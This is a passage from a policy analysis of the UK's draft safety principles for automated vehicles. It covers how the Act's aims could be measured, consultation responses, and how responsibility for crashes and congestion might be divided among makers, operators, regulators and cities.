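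The department proposes to assess the second aim once vehicles are in use. The minister must monitor the vehicles and publish a report each year on how far both aims are being met. But the department hasn't yet chosen the measures, and it expects early British fleets to be too small for statistically significant conclusions in the short to medium term. It also warns that problems with some police forces' records make local comparisons unreliable. For the first few years, then, the department will be relying on its expectation that well-behaved vehicles make roads safer, without being able to measure whether the second aim is being met.

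A fall in casualties wouldn't be enough to show that the second aim has been met. In January 2026 the government set a target of cutting deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035. If its other measures work, roads will get safer whether or not automated vehicles help. The Act compares road safety with what "it would otherwise be", so measuring the effect requires comparison areas or some other estimate of road safety without the vehicles. Such comparisons are easiest to plan before the first large launches.

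### What respondents wanted

The 80 responses from 2025 include objections to both tests. Some respondents thought a human standard was too low, since passengers expect trains and aircraft to be much safer than cars. Others said nobody had a practical way to compare vehicles with human drivers at the necessary scale. Several industry respondents thought the comparison unnecessary, because manufacturers will already have to submit a safety case under the new UN rules. One suggestion was to judge vehicles at first on whether their makers had followed good engineering practice, and to compare them with human drivers later, as data from real use accumulated.

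Fewer respondents raised effects on the whole system, but some of their proposals were specific. One suggested tracking human driving standards over time, in case the vehicles make people worse drivers, which would directly measure a spillover. Another warned that overcautious vehicles might provoke more aggressive driving. Several wanted a principle on how well the vehicles fit into the wider transport system, but the department didn't include one in its draft.

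The new consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). CIHT (2026), a professional body for people who work in highways and transport, asked for a measurable reduction in deaths and serious injuries, and for safety assessments that cover the whole road network as well as each vehicle. It also warned that automated vehicles could add traffic and draw passengers away from buses and trains. ITS UK, which represents transport technology companies, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective measures and practical requirements for evidence. Clear requirements would help the industry, because a company can't plan its tests without knowing what evidence it needs.

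The government hasn't yet published a final statement. MPs debated the rules on 25 November, and the minister Justin Madders confirmed that vehicles will face continuing monitoring on the road, according to Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*. The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the draft sets no competence requirement for people who repair the vehicles and recalibrate their sensors. That worry is reasonable because a badly adjusted camera could make a car more dangerous than the one that passed the test. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament in June that the final text would come before it in 2027. The department expects the rest of the rules to be in place in the second half of that year.

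### Who should answer for what

Responsibility for the first aim is fairly clear. The draft makes a regulated company responsible for ensuring that each vehicle continues to meet the standard. According to a statement published by UK Parliament, a person in the driving seat won't be responsible for how the car drives itself, but they must take over when the car gives them due warning. The minister may also refer to the principles when deciding whether to investigate or penalise a company.

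Responsibility for the second aim is much less clear. The minister has to report on it, but the draft attaches no consequence to a bad report. If every company followed every principle and the roads still became more dangerous, no company would have broken a rule. The minister who authorised the vehicles would also be assessing that decision. The independent investigators the Act provides for could help, as the German investigators did after Überlingen by looking beyond the two crews.

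A sensible way to divide responsibility is to ask who could have known about a problem and fixed it. The maker controls the software, so it should answer for how each car drives and for faults that all its cars share. It should also have to show what its cars do when they lose their connection or traffic signals fail. The operator decides how many cars to run, how many remote workers to employ and how quickly a crew can move a stranded car. It should answer for queues and blocked roads, even if it bought the cars from another company. Waymo is in effect both maker and operator, but a company that only makes the software can't decide how many staff an operator hires.

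That leaves effects that no company could find or fix alone. Suppose a regulator detects 400 extra crashes among a city's human drivers, and three fleets do 60%, 30% and 10% of the driverless miles. If it charged the companies by mileage, they would pay for 240, 120 and 40 crashes respectively. This is simple but may be quite wrong, because the smallest fleet could have caused most of the crashes by braking abruptly. It also gives each company little reason to improve its cars, since its rivals would share the saving. If the regulator had made the companies launch in different districts or at different times, it could compare their effects. Even without that, it could limit the damage by stopping all three from adding cars while it finds out who caused the crashes, which it must know before punishing anyone.

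Cities also need some of this responsibility, because they are the first to notice blocked streets and delayed ambulances. Under the 2024 Act, a driverless service that resembles a taxi needs consent from the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses road danger, congestion and emergency services as criteria for this consent. A city could, for instance, limit fleet size as a condition of consent and raise the limit after a successful drill with its fire service.

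Neither a city nor a national regulator can do this job without mileage data. A couple of respondents in 2025 asked the government to record how many miles people and automated vehicles drive, and many wanted companies to report their miles. British regulators could require these reports from the first day of service, which would avoid the American problem of knowing how many crashes a company has had but not how far its cars have driven.
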